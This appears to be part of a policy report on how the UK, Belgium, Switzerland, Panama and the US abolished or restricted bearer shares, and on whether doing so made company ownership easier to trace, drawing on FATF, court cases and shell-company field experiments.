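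FATF generally argues for flexibility because countries have different legal and financial systems and so "cannot all take identical measures" (FATF, 2012). In a country where investors already hold all their shares through banks, the banks' records may be the obvious place to look for the owners. FATF's *Guidance on Beneficial Ownership of Legal Persons* (2023) adds that countries with several sources of ownership information had done better in evaluations than those with only one. This is a good reason to keep the banks' records, but also a reason to have a central register.

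A stronger argument for immobilisation is that it stops the certificate from moving. If an owner registers with the government but keeps the certificate at home, the register may be wrong the next day, unless the law makes a sale invalid until the register is updated. If a bank holds the certificate, the owner cannot secretly hand it to someone else, so the holding can be traced, and a court can freeze it by ordering the bank to block any transfer.

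That protection depends on the custodian. A large, supervised bank with a reputation to lose is likely to check who its client is and obey a court order. A small law firm that earns its fees from clients who want secrecy has less reason to look closely, and may argue that professional confidentiality prevents it from answering. FATF requires custodians to identify the holder fully and to be supervised, but it had found in its own evaluations that many countries enforced such rules poorly.

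The two approaches are compatible. A country could require a bank to keep the certificates and to report each owner, and every later change of ownership, to a central register. FATF's standard is a minimum, so countries can do this.

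## How did countries deal with bearer shares already issued?

A ban on new bearer shares does not affect the certificates people already hold. The government does not know where these certificates are, and often the company does not either, so nobody can write to the owners or collect them. But owners need the company to count their votes and pay their dividends, and a legislature can order it to stop doing both.

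Countries that abolished bearer shares, often to satisfy FATF and the Global Forum, have therefore tended to follow the same sequence:

1. Companies stop issuing new bearer shares.
2. Holders get a deadline to identify themselves and become registered shareholders.
3. If they miss it, the company withholds their votes and dividends.
4. If they still do not come forward, someone cancels or sells the shares.

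The third step pressures holders without anyone having to find them. It works less well if the holder also runs the company, because the people who should withhold the dividend then take orders from the holder. The fourth step is needed because the company would otherwise have shares that nobody could vote and an unknown owner who might reappear at any time.

Converting existing bearer shares can take a long time. In the Netherlands, the last deadline for converting individual bearer shares expired only on 1 January 2026 (Rank, 2026, *Farewell to the bearer share*).

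### The United Kingdom cancelled the shares

British bearer shares took the form of bearer share warrants, and few companies issued them. In 2007 FATF's assessors suggested that the UK reconsider them, given the "apparent lack of demand". In June 2013 the government promised the other G8 countries that it would act, and Parliament abolished the warrants on a tight schedule through the Small Business, Enterprise and Employment Act 2015.

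| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 26 May 2015 | Ban on new warrants; holders can start surrendering old ones for registered shares |
| Late June 2015 | Deadline for the company's first notice to holders |
| Late December 2015 | Votes and dividends suspended; any later sale of a warrant is void |
| Late January 2016 | Deadline for the company's second notice |
| Late February 2016 | Right to surrender ends |
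| Late May 2016 | Deadline for the company to ask a court to cancel what is left |

The company had to publish each notice in the Gazette, the government's official newspaper, and on its website if it had one. It also had to contact the holder in its usual way. Company officers who failed to give the notices or apply to the court committed an offence, so the government could enforce the law against people it could identify.

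From December, the company had to put dividends on the remaining warrants into a separate interest-bearing account. A holder who surrendered a warrant by the February deadline received this money and regained all the rights attached to the shares.

After that, the court had to cancel both the warrant and the shares if the holder had received proper notice. If not, it had to allow another two months for surrender before the cancellation took effect.

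When a court cancelled shares, the company had to pay into court their nominal value (the amount stated on the share, often £1), any premium the first buyer had paid above that, and the withheld dividends. The former holder could claim the money between six months and three years after the cancellation, but only if exceptional circumstances had prevented them from surrendering the warrant. If the company had failed, a liquidator could claim the nominal value and premium. Anything left went to the Treasury.

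Five years later, BEIS, the government's business department, reviewed the results. According to its *Post-Implementation Review of Regulations Prohibiting the Use of Bearer Shares* (2020), 1,233 companies had bearer shares before the act, of which 787 were trading and 960 were small. By May 2020 the companies register showed only 12 companies with bearer shares, with 40 shareholders between them. Ten of the 12 were in liquidation, being struck off or being restored to the register.

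The government had estimated the cost at £1.2 million over ten years. Most of this was the £840,000 that about 3,000 shareholders would spend converting their shares, at £280 per shareholder. The government also considered requiring holders to deposit their warrants with a bank, but rejected this because businesses would have to keep paying for it. BEIS did not report how much money companies had paid into court or how much had gone unclaimed.

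The review concluded that compliance was 100 per cent, which was too high. It described the shares in the two remaining live companies as "effectively void", but under the act suspended shares continue to exist until a court cancels them. The review also counted companies by searching the register for the words "bearer" and "warrant", a search that could find only companies that had described their shares correctly.

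### The company that the search missed

Waterside Nursery Limited owned the land under a plant nursery, and its income came from the rent. In January 2000 it issued a single bearer warrant for all 1,000 of its £1 shares, and its director, James Finlayson, took the warrant by hand to a trustee in Guernsey. Finlayson was the trust's only beneficiary. From 2001 the company wrongly told Companies House, which runs the companies register, that the trustee was a registered shareholder.

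Companies House therefore had no reason to pursue the company, and neither Finlayson nor the trustee learned of the new law. The company gave no notices and did not apply to a court. Finlayson discovered the problem in 2021, when he took advice about transferring the shares. By then the law had suspended all voting rights in the company for more than five years.

The company asked the High Court for the two-month grace period almost five years after the deadline for applying. In 2021, another judge had refused a late application from Charles Stanley, whose warrants represented 0.16 per cent of its capital. That judge thought the time limits were strict and that Charles Stanley could cancel the shares through an ordinary reduction of capital, which it later did.

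Falk (2022), in *In the Matter of Waterside Nursery Limited*, disagreed. A reduction of capital requires a shareholder vote, and at Waterside nobody could vote. If the court refused every late application, the shares would stay "in limbo", neither registered nor cancelled, although Parliament had meant to get rid of bearer shares. The act already made delay an offence by the company's officers. She thought it would be odd to make holders worse off because the company had failed to warn them and then applied late. She gave the trustee two months to surrender the warrant.

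The case also shows that a suspension may achieve little in a company with one owner. Waterside had routinely sent the trustee dividends and notices of meetings, as if the shares were registered. From the end of 2015 it should have put the dividends into a separate account, but the only person who could have done this was Finlayson, who did not know of the rule and was the trust's only beneficiary. Falk made no finding about the dividends or any offence.

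### Belgium sold the shares

Belgium started ten years earlier and gave owners much longer. Its act of 14 December 2005 covered bearer bonds as well as shares. Companies had to stop issuing bearer securities in 2008, and holders had until the end of 2013 to convert the old ones into registered securities or book entries. The law then converted the rest automatically and suspended the rights attached to them, but owners could still come forward during 2014.

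The government also taxed conversions, at 1 per cent in 2012 and 2 per cent in 2013, which gave owners a reason to convert early. In 2014 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in *Gielen* that EU law did not allow a government to tax conversions it had made compulsory.

The sale began in 2015 under two royal decrees, which Eubelius' *Abolition of bearer securities* (2014) describes. Companies had to offer the unclaimed securities for sale, and buyers received their voting and dividend rights. Lexgo's *De volgende fase van de afschaffing van effecten aan toonder* explains that the company first deducted the cost of converting and selling the securities from the proceeds. The company paid the rest to the Deposit and Consignment Fund, a state body that keeps money for absent owners. The fund also took any securities that the company had not sold by 30 November 2015.

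From January 2016 the original owner could claim the money, or the unsold securities, after paying a fine. The fine started at 10 per cent of the value and rose by 10 percentage points each year, so it would reach 100 per cent in 2025, leaving the owner nothing to claim.

The National Bank of Belgium, a central bank that also has private shareholders, reported putting 513 unclaimed shares up for sale from 25 February 2015. About one in 780 of its 400,000 shares was therefore still unclaimed after nine years. This proportion is a poor guide to the national total, because a central bank keeps good records and its shares were valuable enough for most owners to remember them. Small family companies may have lost touch with more of their shareholders.

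### Switzerland converted first and looked for the owners later

Switzerland first tried to keep bearer shares and identify their owners. From July 2015, anyone who acquired bearer shares in an unlisted company had one month to report it to the company. Until they did, they could not vote, and they lost any dividends due in the meantime.

In 2016 the Global Forum decided that these rules did not ensure that companies could identify every holder in time. The Bundesrat, Switzerland's government, warned in its 2018 message to parliament, *Botschaft zur Umsetzung der Empfehlungen des Globalen Forums über Transparenz und Informationsaustausch*, that if the country left bearer shares as they were, its overall rating could fall to a failing grade and other countries might blacklist it. Brazil, Italy and Portugal had blacklisted Switzerland before, and Brazilian companies that dealt with Swiss ones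 had faced special tax rules as a result.

Switzerland's main business federation, economiesuisse, accepted that the country should take account of the Global Forum's recommendations but opposed abolishing bearer shares in unlisted companies. The government went ahead with abolition but made two concessions. It let companies keep bearer shares as book entries with a Swiss custodian, and gave holders who had not reported themselves five years instead of 18 months to come forward.

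The Swiss act came into force on 1 November 2019. The Federal Council (2019) explained that bearer shares would be allowed only if the company had securities listed on a stock exchange or the shares were book entries. All other bearer shares would become registered shares on 1 May 2021, and those whose owners had not come forward would become void on 1 November 2024.

Switzerland converted bearer shares into registered shares quickly because shareholders did not have to hand in their paper certificates. On 30 April 2021, about 20,000 of the country's roughly 226,000 companies limited by shares still had bearer shares on the register, according to the Bundesrat's *Umsetzung des Bundesgesetzes zur Umsetzung der Empfehlungen des Globalen Forums* (2021). Several thousand of these companies had already voted to convert. The law converted the other companies' bearer shares the next day, and officials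 updated up to 1,700 register entries a day. Only about 50 companies used an exception, two-thirds of them because they were listed on a stock exchange.

The automatic conversion suited many small companies because they had never heard of the new law. But it did not identify a company's shareholders, and business associations told the government that some companies did not know theirs and could not fill in the register properly.

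CMS's *Loss of property rights to converted bearer shares* (2024) explains that an owner who had not reported by May 2021 first needed the company's consent to have their name recorded, which the company could refuse only on reasonable grounds. The owner then had to prove to a court every transfer of the shares from the first holder onwards. This could be difficult, because the parties to an earlier sale might have kept no receipt.

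On 1 November 2024 the unclaimed shares became void, and the company received new shares in itself to replace them. This happened automatically under the final act, though the government's draft had required a court order. The directors could sell the new shares, cancel them, give them to the other shareholders or buy them themselves. If the company then held more than 10 per cent of its own capital, it had two years to sell or cancel the excess.

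CMS described an odd way that an outsider might get a company for nothing. Suppose nobody claims any of the company's shares, and the directors sell them all to him for 1 million francs, which goes to the company. As its only shareholder, he may be able to pay the money straight back to himself as a dividend, and the law has no rule against this.

Owners who were not at fault can claim compensation from the company until 31 October 2034. Someone might qualify if they lived abroad and had no chance to learn of the law, or if they inherited the shares and found out too late. The company owes them the lower of the shares' real value when the law converted them and their real value at the time of the claim. It is unclear how to value an unlisted share years later. The company has to pay only if it has enough distributable equity.

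There may never be a reliable count of the shares that became void. The Bundesrat noted that late registrations and compensation claims are between shareholders and their companies, and that nobody has to report them.

### Panama locked the certificates up

Panama let companies keep bearer shares but made owners deposit the certificates with a custodian. Law 47 of August 2013 gave owners of existing certificates until 2018 to do so. In April 2015, while Panama was on FATF's public list, Law 18 moved the deadline to 31 December 2015. FATF took the country off the list in February 2016.

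Panamanian banks, trust companies, brokers and lawyers could act as custodians, and so could some foreign financial institutions. The custodian had to record who owned the shares and tell the authorities if they asked, but the owner's name did not go into a public register. The Tax Justice Network later criticised FATF's standard for allowing this arrangement.

A company that wanted to keep bearer shares had to register a decision to adopt the custody system by the deadline. Otherwise, the law treated its articles as prohibiting bearer shares. An owner who had not deposited a certificate could no longer exercise the rights it carried against the company. The main sanction was therefore suspension of rights, as in Britain, but without the British cancellation procedure or the Belgian sale.

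Panama's law was the mildest of the four for owners who met the deadline. They had to pay a custodian's fee, but their shares stayed in bearer form and they were not publicly identified. The law also left less information about owners who did not come forward, because Panama has no record of undeposited certificates comparable to the sale proceeds in Belgium's state fund or the payments into court in Britain.

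### The United States stopped only new certificates

In the United States, the states make most company law. Delaware barred companies from issuing bearer share certificates in 2002, and Nevada and Wyoming did so in 2007. Congress extended the ban to the whole country in the Corporate Transparency Act, which became law on 1 January 2021. Under section 5336(f) of title 31 of the US Code, a corporation, limited liability company or similar entity formed under the law of a state or Indian tribe "may not issue a certificate in bearer form".

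The US federal ban on issuing bearer shares is only the first step of the sequence. It sets no deadline for surrendering old certificates and does not suspend or cancel the rights attached to them. This probably matters less than it would have in Switzerland, because American companies had long kept registers of their shareholders and seldom issued bearer shares. Still, the ban gave nobody a reason to find out how many old certificates remained.

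### What could a late owner recover?

Suppose a company is worth £5 million and has 10,000 shares, which it issued at their nominal value of £1 each. Maria has a bearer warrant for 1,000 of them, worth £500,000. She misses every deadline, and in the meantime the company sets aside £10,000 of dividends for her.

In Britain, if the company gave the proper notices, the court must cancel Maria's shares. The company pays £11,000 into court: £1,000 in nominal value and £10,000 in dividends. If Maria was seriously ill throughout, she can probably claim this money. If she was careless or did not want to give her name, she gets nothing. The other shareholders gain most of what she loses, because the remaining 9,000 shares represent the whole company and each rises in value from £500 to about £555.

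British law gives an owner two more months to surrender her warrant if the company failed to warn her and she did not otherwise know. She can then recover all the shares and the dividends. The law is very harsh on an owner who received a proper notice but was too ill to respond.

Suppose the company is Belgian and the same figures are in euros. In 2015 the company sells Maria's shares for €500,000 and deducts €5,000 in costs, so €495,000 goes to the state fund. She can claim the money without an excuse. After the fine, she gets €445,500 if she claims in 2016, €247,500 in 2020 and nothing in 2025.

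In Switzerland, what a holder receives depends on whether she was at fault and how much money the company has. The table includes dividends only for Britain, where they make up most of the payment.

| Law | Maria was careless | Maria was too ill to act |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom, after proper notice | Nothing | £11,000 |
| Switzerland | Nothing | Up to 500,000 francs, if the company has enough free equity |
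| Belgium, claim made in 2016 | €445,500 | €445,500 |
| Belgium, claim made in 2025 | Nothing | Nothing |

The Belgian figures assume that someone pays full value for Maria's shares. A buyer might offer far less for a tenth of a private company, since a small shareholder has little influence and may struggle to resell. If the best offer were €200,000, Maria would get €175,500 in 2016, which is still about 16 times the most she could get in Britain.

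### Is cancellation expropriation?

Maria's shares were lawful when she got them, and her only mistake may have been missing a deadline. Falk wrote that a British cancellation order involves "effective expropriation", and CMS used similar words about the Swiss law.

In Europe, the main legal test comes from Article 1 of the first protocol to the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects possessions. Courts distinguish between taking someone's property and controlling how they use it. A government that takes property must normally pay an amount reasonably related to its value. If it only controls the use, it must strike a fair balance between the owner and the public, and may not have to pay.

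While the bill was before Parliament, the British government defended the measure in *Small Business Enterprise and Employment Bill European Convention on Human Rights*, a memorandum from BIS, then the business department. The government argued that the law only controlled the use of property, because every holder could keep the shares by registering them. It said cancellation was the final sanction, without which the people the policy targeted would not come forward. It also said the payment into court would protect those who were "unable, rather than unwilling" to surrender their warrants in time.

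The memorandum relied partly on *J.A. Pye (Oxford) Ltd v United Kingdom* (2007), in which a company lost 23 hectares of development land because its neighbours had occupied it for twelve years and the company had not sued to recover it. The European Court of Human Rights held, by ten votes to seven, that this was a control of the use of property and that Britain did not have to compensate the company. The comparison supports the government's position because Pye could also have kept its property by taking a simple step in time, although it had twelve years to act rather than the nine months given to holders of British warrants.

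This seems a good answer for someone who received the notice and chose to stay anonymous. Registration took away the holder's secrecy and the ability to transfer the shares by hand, but not their economic value. The Bundesrat made the related point that Switzerland's 2015 reporting rules had already made bearer shares so similar to registered ones that conversion barely changed a shareholder's rights and duties.

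The answer is much weaker for someone like Maria. The memorandum justified moving value to the other shareholders by saying that they were willing to be transparent and the holder had chosen not to be, but Maria made no such choice because she was too ill to act. The government accepted that owners like her deserved compensation, yet the formula could give them only a tiny fraction of what they had lost.

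BIS gave three reasons for paying only the nominal value. A shareholder who surrendered shares to the company in other circumstances would get no more. Most of the companies were small and private, so nobody traded their shares and any valuation would be expensive and perhaps spurious. And the company had to fund the payment, so paying the market value might put it out of business.

The last reason is the strongest, but it applies only if the company has to pay in cash. Parliament could instead have let blameless owners recover their shares, or required the company to issue new ones. The Belgian method also avoids the problem, because the buyer provides the money and the sale sets the price. But the other shareholders may be the only people who want a small stake in a private company, and they have no reason to offer much for it.

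Under the Swiss act, the shares of blameless owners became void in 2024 along with those of careless owners, which is why the act lets blameless owners claim compensation. If the company cannot afford to pay, they get no more than the careless owners do. This does not fit well with the Swiss government's argument in 2021 that owners would lose their shares only if they had neglected their duty to report.

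Falk had to decide what the British act meant, and did not have to decide whether it breached the Convention. She read it in favour of holders who had received no warning, because the act gave them a second chance and because she applied the principle that a law should penalise people only if it does so clearly. Her ruling protects owners whose companies failed to notify them, but not an owner who was too ill to act on a proper notice.

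## Did abolition reveal who owns companies?

There is good evidence that bearer shares became rare as countries abolished them. It is much less clear that authorities can now identify more owners, and hardly anyone has measured the effect on crime.

### Bearer shares became rare

Bearer shares had almost disappeared in Britain within about five years of the ban. For offshore centres, which sell companies mainly to foreigners, the best evidence is the Panama Papers, a leak of 11.5 million records from the Panamanian law firm Mossack Fonseca. The firm had created 214,000 shell companies (companies with no real business). The International Consortium of Investigative Journalists (ICIJ) began publishing stories based on the records in 2016.

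The British Virgin Islands (BVI), the largest seller of offshore companies, tightened its rules in two steps. According to the World Bank's *The Puppet Masters*, companies formed from January 2005 had to deposit any bearer certificates with a custodian. Older companies came under similar rules in 2010. ICIJ's *The hunt for bearer shares* reports that Mossack Fonseca responded to the first step by moving its bearer-share clients to Panama, which had no such rule.

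Panama soon stopped being a refuge. In *After the Media Circus, What (If Anything) Have We Learned* (2016), Jason Sharman, a political scientist who studies shell companies, reported that the number of Panamanian companies with bearer shares had fallen from a peak of 6,000 to about 100 by 2015. He called the near disappearance of bearer shares a global success for regulators, at least offshore. Samoa, the Seychelles, Niue and the Bahamas had also abolished them.

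Mossack Fonseca's overall business was shrinking in these years. It set up over 12,000 companies a year in 2005 and 2006 but only about 4,000 in 2015, a fall of two-thirds. The number of its bearer-share companies fell by 98 per cent, so the firm's decline probably explains only a small part of that drop. Some clients may have taken their bearer shares to a rival firm, but most of the popular places to form bearer-share companies no longer allowed them.

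It is harder to say how much of the fall the bans caused. Panama gave owners until the end of 2015 to deposit their certificates, and by then few were left. Banks had acted earlier. Compliance officers told the World Bank researchers that no bank with proper checks would accept a company whose bearer shares could still circulate. Panamanian banks generally refused such companies even while Panamanian law placed no restriction on them. The banks were under pressure from FATF's rules on identifying customers, so regulation still explains some of the fall. But the bans may mostly have eliminated bearer shares that were already inconvenient to own.

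### Can investigators find the owner?

A registered share may be in a nominee's name, so to find the beneficial owner, investigators often need the firm that set up the company to have checked who its customer was.

Authorities sometimes learn who owns a company by asking the firm that handles its registration. Sharman cites a newspaper report that in 2015 the BVI's financial intelligence unit made 90 requests to Mossack Fonseca and obtained the names of 89 beneficial owners. This is one of the few direct counts of how often an authority gets an answer, but it covers one firm in one place and does not show how many of the names were correct.

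A much larger test gave worse results. *Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?* (Findley, Gullo and colleagues, 2022) describes two rounds of an experiment by Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Sharman. In 2010–11 the three found 3,773 incorporation firms through internet searches and sent them 7,146 emails from invented consultants. Each consultant said he wanted a company to limit his liability, pay less tax and keep his affairs confidential, and asked which identity documents the firm needed. The researchers sent about 5,400 more in 2020–21.

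| Response | 2010–11 | 2020–21 |
|---|---|---|
| No reply | 60.5% | 61.9% |
| Refused the customer | 10.5% | 14.5% |
| Asked for authenticated identification | 9.7% | 5.6% |
| Asked for identification, but not authenticated | 10.2% | 9.1% |
| Asked for no identification | 8.7% | 10.0% |

Of the firms that replied, 22 per cent offered a company without asking for any identification in the first round and about 26 per cent in the second. A customer who wanted an untraceable company would have needed to approach about 11 firms in the first round and 10 in the second.

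The small rise may mean nothing, because the second list of firms was longer and the researchers compiled it differently. But many countries had adopted new rules on beneficial ownership between the two rounds, and the experiment shows no improvement. The researchers recorded only what firms offered by email, so some firms might have asked for a passport later. They also did not ask for bearer shares. They tested whether anyone would have known who the customer was, and a ban on bearer shares achieves little without that knowledge.

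Firms in offshore centres were less likely to offer untraceable companies than firms in the rich countries that had pressed those centres to reform. In the first round, a customer would have needed to approach more than 25 offshore firms to get an untraceable company, but only about 10 firms in OECD countries. American firms rarely answered. Of the 660 replies from the United States, 274 offered a company without identification and only 62 asked for any.

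Findley and colleagues also compared the first round's results with an index of each jurisdiction's written rules in 2010. Places with stricter rules tended to have more compliant firms, but the rules accounted for only about 17 per cent of the variation. The United States was the clearest case of firms doing worse than their country's laws would suggest.

The firms were not very sensitive to warning signs either. *Results from the First International Field Experiment on Corporate Transparency* (Findley, Nielson and Sharman, 2014) reported that firms were less likely to follow the rules when the customer offered to pay extra or seemed to pose a risk of corruption, although fewer firms replied to customers who seemed to pose that risk. Mentioning international law made no significant difference.

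The researchers later formed real shell companies and asked banks for accounts in the companies' names. ICIJ's *Researchers took shell companies on a global shopping trip with financial institutions* (2021) reports that the study covered 5,000 banks and 7,000 intermediary firms. Some of the companies showed signs of corruption, terrorist financing or tax evasion, and others looked harmless. *Banking bad?* (Findley, Nielson and Sharman, 2024) found that banks treated the two kinds almost the same.

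This seems to conflict with the evidence that banks drove out bearer shares. One explanation is that a junior employee can apply a "no bearer shares" rule from a checklist, while deciding whether a registered shareholder is really acting for someone else takes judgement. The researchers thought that habit and routine might explain the banks' behaviour better than weighing risk against reward. If so, banks would be good at enforcing a ban on bearer shares but much worse at noticing what replaced them.

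Official reviews also find more progress on abolishing bearer shares than on identifying owners. Most countries that the Global Forum had reviewed by 2019 had dealt with their bearer shares. But the OECD's *Beneficial Ownership and Tax Transparency* (2024), a report to the G20, found that close to half of the 112 jurisdictions it covered had severe deficiencies in their laws on the beneficial ownership of companies and trusts, or in how they applied them. The results for bank accounts were satisfactory.

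By November 2024 the Global Forum had reviewed 139 members in its second round. The OECD's *15 Years* (2024) reports that 88 per cent had a good overall rating, but nearly half lacked a satisfactory rating for ownership information. These ratings describe countries' systems and do not measure how often a tax office that asks for a company's owner gets the right name. A country with a poor rating may still answer many requests correctly.

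### Nominees, chains and trusts

People who wanted to hide their ownership had alternatives to bearer shares. The World Bank study recorded the methods people used in its 150 corruption cases.

| Method | Share of the 150 cases |
|---|---|
| Nominee or front man of any kind | More than two-thirds |
| Informal front man, such as a relative or friend | Nearly half |
| Trust | About 15% |
| Bearer shares | About 1% |

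The figures show that nominees were already the usual method when many countries still allowed bearer shares, not that people switched to nominees after a ban. Banks' refusal to deal with bearer shares may have contributed to the preference for nominees. The figures may also undercount bearer shares, because an investigation that ended at an untraceable certificate might never have become a case. Investigators from Latin America and the Caribbean told the researchers that bearer shares were still obstructing their work.

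The researchers bought companies themselves to see how easily an owner could hide. A British firm sold them one with bearer share warrants, a nominee director and a nominee secretary for £515.95. The purchase took less than a day, and the firm did not ask for identification. A Nevada firm charged $3,695 for a company with a nominee director and nominee shareholders, and helped them open an account for it at a major American bank. The firm and the bank both accepted a scan of a driving licence with an old address. The company with nominee shareholders cost more than the one with bearer share warrants, but the difference would hardly matter to someone hiding millions.

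An owner can also hide by making one company a shareholder or director of another. Between 1992 and 1994 Citibank helped Raúl Salinas, the brother of Mexico's president, transfer $100 million abroad. The bank set up an offshore company called Trocca to hold his assets, with three Panamanian companies as its directors and a Cayman Islands company as a principal shareholder. An investigator could have had accurate lists of Trocca's directors and shareholders without finding Salinas's name. The World Bank researchers examined company registers in 40 jurisdictions and found that most allowed one company to be a director of another.

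Each extra company in an ownership chain may mean another request to another country. Honest businesses also commonly use such chains, so a bank cannot simply reject them. One compliance officer's rule of thumb was to demand a very good explanation if more than three layers separated the account from a person.

Trusts may have become more attractive as the rules on companies tightened. In a trust, a trustee legally owns assets for the benefit of others. Haberly, Shipley and Barrington (2023), in *Corruption, Shell Companies and Financial Secrecy*, concluded that trusts had a growing advantage in secrecy because many countries that registered the owners of companies did not do the same for trusts. The gap was widest offshore. The World Bank's figure of 15 per cent could well be too low. Investigators said prosecutors often left trusts out of the charges because they were so difficult to deal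 with.

Hidden ownership can also move to another country, as it did from the BVI to Panama. ICIJ's *Seven years after the Panama Papers, the country sees a dramatic decrease* reports that company registrations later fell in both places while rising in Delaware. Haberly, Garrod and Barrington (2024) found that many sanctioned and criminal networks had shifted from the United Kingdom towards Dubai and Hong Kong. Neither finding isolates the effect of abolishing bearer shares, since taxes, sanctions and bad publicity also affect where people form companies.

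### Is a nominee better than nobody?

Defenders of abolition can reply that a nominee is at least a named person whom the police can question and a court can punish. With bearer shares, even the people running the company might not know who owned it. One firm that sold such companies advertised this as an advantage, suggesting that a nominee officer could say, "I don't know who owns the company, and I can prove it."

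A case from Zambia shows how useful that ignorance could be. A London solicitor had set up a BVI company to buy a block of flats and an apartment hotel in Belgium. An English judge later found that the purchase was a reward for Faustin Kabwe, a friend and adviser of Zambia's former president Frederick Chiluba, for his part in a conspiracy to take public money. When regulators asked the solicitor who owned the company, he said he had no idea whether Kabwe or somebody else held the bearer shares. (The Court of Appeal later decided that the solicitor had been negligent rather than dishonest.)

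Registered shares would have required a named shareholder. But the scheme also used nominee directors and a Luxembourg company, and a nominee at a trust company held the bearer shares. Abolishing bearer shares would have removed only one layer of concealment.

Investigators told the World Bank researchers that they would rather corrupt officials used friends and relatives as nominees than professionals. A friend who claims to own a company cannot rely on bank secrecy or professional privilege, and usually confesses when the police arrive. "It's not like they're under a Mafia code," one investigator said. Personal connections can also lead back to the owner. Kenneth Rijock, a former money launderer, described using high-school yearbooks to find a suspect's childhood friends.

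A professional nominee in another country is less helpful to police. It may have many clients, a contract that protects it against legal costs, and no duty to answer a foreign police force. If the nominee is regulated, it should have identified the beneficial owner and be able to name them to the local authorities, but the experiment with incorporation firms suggests that many do not check.

A nominee does, then, usually give investigators somewhere to start. Using a nominee also makes hiding ownership more expensive and riskier, because the owner has to trust someone who could reveal the owner's identity or keep the assets. Investigators are better off than when the owner could keep a bearer certificate in a safe, but worse off than if they knew who the owner was. Nobody seems to have measured how often a nominee leads them to the right person.

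### Did crime fall?

No study appears to isolate the effect of abolishing bearer shares on crime. The main obstacle is that countries adopted many rules at once. In Britain, for example, the act that abolished bearer shares also created a public register of the people who control companies. If money laundering through British companies had halved in 2017, it would have been hard to tell which change was responsible.

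Haberly, Gullo and colleagues (2024), in *The Regulation of Illicit Financial Flows (RIFF) dataset*, recorded 23 kinds of rule in 70 jurisdictions for each year from 1990 to 2020, including limits on bearer shares. They found that reforms tended to occur together. Anti-money-laundering duties mostly rose together, and so did ownership registers and the automatic exchange of tax information. An analyst can separate the effect of one rule only if enough countries adopted it at a different time from the other rules. The analyst also needs a measure of crime, and estimates of illicit money are poor.

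One way to avoid the second problem is to study shell companies instead. GI ACE (2022), a British-funded research programme on corruption, described a plan to test how changes in offshore rules affected the number of high-risk shell companies formed by clients from poorer countries. The researchers used leaked records of 36,000 company formations. None of the four main findings they published in 2023 concerned bearer shares. One finding was that people in very corrupt countries formed more shell companies when the regime was secure and fewer when it lost power. A fall in new companies could therefore reflect politics rather than regulation.

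The reforms together seem to have raised some tax. The OECD counts over €130 billion in extra revenue that governments have identified since 2009 through voluntary disclosure programmes, offshore tax investigations and similar efforts. Much of this could have come from giving tax authorities access to bank account information, and the total does not show how much bearer-share rules contributed.

The corruption cases suggest that abolition by itself probably had little effect, at least on that kind of crime. Bearer shares appeared in about 1 per cent of the 150 cases, or one or two of them. Even if abolition had prevented every such scheme and nobody had switched to a nominee, about 99 per cent of the cases would have remained. The proportion may have been higher in earlier decades or among undetected schemes, but it would have to be many times higher for abolition to have reduced corruption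 much, given how easily people could switch to other methods.

### Ownership registers in retreat

A register of beneficial owners is meant to record the person behind any nominees or ownership chains. It works only if the information is true. In 2022 Findley and colleagues noted that registers generally relied on owners' own statements, and that Britain's included a Mr Jesus Christ living in "Heaven". Britain began phasing in compulsory identity checks in November 2025.

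In the European Union, the main dispute has been over who may see the registers of company owners. A 2018 directive required member states to let any member of the public see who owned a company. In November 2022, in *WM and Sovim SA v Luxembourg Business Registers*, the EU's Court of Justice struck down this requirement. It held that opening the registers to everyone seriously interfered with owners' privacy and that lawmakers had not shown this to be strictly necessary. Several countries quickly closed their registers to the public.

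Police and tax authorities could still use the registers after the ruling. The Court accepted that journalists and campaign groups working against money laundering have a legitimate interest in the information. A 2024 directive gave them a right of access on that basis, and member states had until July 2026 to put it into effect.

Restricting access still hinders journalists and campaigners. Haberly and colleagues point out that these groups often expose financial crime before governments investigate it. Someone with a legitimate interest may have to apply and wait, whereas anyone could browse an open register. Offshore access has often been far narrower. In 2019 the BVI reportedly gave only two employees of its investigation agency full access to its ownership database.

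The United States has gone further and stopped collecting most of the information. The Corporate Transparency Act, which banned bearer certificates in 2021, also required most companies to report their beneficial owners to a non-public register at the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN). Bisanz, Resnikoff and colleagues report in *FinCEN Permanently Eliminates BOI Reporting Requirements for US Companies and US Persons* that the rule took effect in January 2024 and covered about 32 million companies. After a series of court challenges, FinCEN exempted all domestic companies in March 2025, which left about 20,000 foreign ones.

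In August 2026 FinCEN made the exemption permanent. Foreign companies that still have to report do not have to name American owners. FinCEN will also delete the information it has already collected about Americans and domestic companies. In the U.S. Treasury Department's *FinCEN Permanently Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements* (2026), Secretary Scott Bessent said that the change would relieve millions of law-abiding business owners without compromising national security.

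The exemption spared 32 million companies the nuisance of reporting, and nearly all of them were probably harmless. It is also available to the few that are not. A foreign official who wants to hide money in the United States can form a Delaware company instead of registering a foreign one, and the company will not have to tell FinCEN who owns it.

The exemption for domestic companies may not be permanent, the law firm Butler Snow says in *FinCEN Finalizes Changes to the Corporate Transparency Act*. Congress has not repealed the reporting law, so a future Treasury could withdraw the exemption, although it would have to collect the deleted information again.

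The exemption covers only reporting, so the ban on bearer certificates remains. An American company must therefore have registered owners, but they can be nominees, and no federal register shows whom they act for. Banks still have to ask many companies who their beneficial owners are when they open an account. FinCEN called this requirement an important safeguard but acknowledged that the law requires it to revise the banks' rule as well.

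## Which assets work like bearer securities today?

Bearer bonds and bearer shares have become rare, but people can still hold banknotes, some prepaid cards and many crypto-assets without giving anyone their name. To compare each of these with a bearer bond, it helps to ask whether an issuer has to pay the holder, whether anyone keeps a record of transfers, whether that record names the holder, and whether anyone can block the asset.

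The table gives the answers for assets that people hold themselves. Bitcoin is the oldest and largest crypto-asset. Monero is the most prominent privacy coin, a crypto-asset whose ledger hides who paid whom and how much.

| Asset | Must an issuer pay? | Record of transfers? | Name attached? | Can anyone block it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bearer bond | Yes | No | No | The paying agent, when someone presents it |
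| Banknote | Only by exchanging it for other money | No | No | Nobody, in ordinary use |
| Prepaid card | Yes, up to the balance | Yes, kept by the issuer | Sometimes | The issuer, at any time |
| Stablecoin | Yes, usually a dollar per coin | Yes, public | No | Usually the issuer, at any time |
| Bitcoin | There is no issuer | Yes, public | No | Nobody, until it reaches an intermediary |
| Monero | There is no issuer | Yes, but concealed | No | Nobody, until it reaches an intermediary |

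Someone who holds a crypto-asset directly has a private key, a secret number that authorises payments from an address on the blockchain. Anyone who learns the key can spend the coins, much as anyone who picked up a bearer bond could cash its coupons.

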